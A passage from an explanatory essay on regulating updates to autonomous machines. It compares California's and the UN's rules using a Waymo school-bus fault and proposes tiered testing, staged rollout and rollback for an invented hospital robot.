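California and the UN also treat changes made after approval differently. California lists seven changes that need a modified permit, so a company knows when it must apply for one. The UN rules instead require manufacturers to maintain a process for updates, which is more flexible but relies on the company to recognise which updates are risky.

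Both approaches could have missed the school-bus fault. California's list includes changes to the cars' level of automation and the days they operate, but Waymo's August release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. A reviewer who examined only the prediction method could also have missed the fault, because it arose from the combination of that method with an older feature. The rules should therefore depend on whether an update can change the machine's movements, and the tests should cover the whole machine.

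| Change to the invented robot | What the maker must do first |
|---|---|
| New screen text, with identical commands on all recorded situations | Notify the regulator |
| Lower speed or fewer wards | Notify the regulator and check that the change creates no new danger |
| Retrained controller, same tasks | Repeat the 299 handovers, replay past failures and test the guard against the new controller's unsafe commands |
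| New guard software or sensor | Repeat the staged demands on the guard and the tests for shared causes of failure |
| New gripper, task or group of patients | Apply for approval of the new use |

Even after passing these tests, a retrained controller should start on ten robots. Together they would normally issue about 17 unsafe commands in a month, so twice that number would be a clear warning. Rare faults take longer to detect. If a new version mishandled one in 1,000 encounters with a wheelchair, the maker would need about 3,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

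Urgent repairs are harder to regulate, because a full set of tests can delay a fix that people need. The maker should first restrict the robots' use so that it has time to test the repair. It should also keep the previous version available to reinstall. Waymo found that the school-bus behaviour appeared only with the August release, so reinstalling the earlier software would probably have removed it. The previous version may have faults or fail to work with new equipment, so the maker should test reverting to it before installing each update.
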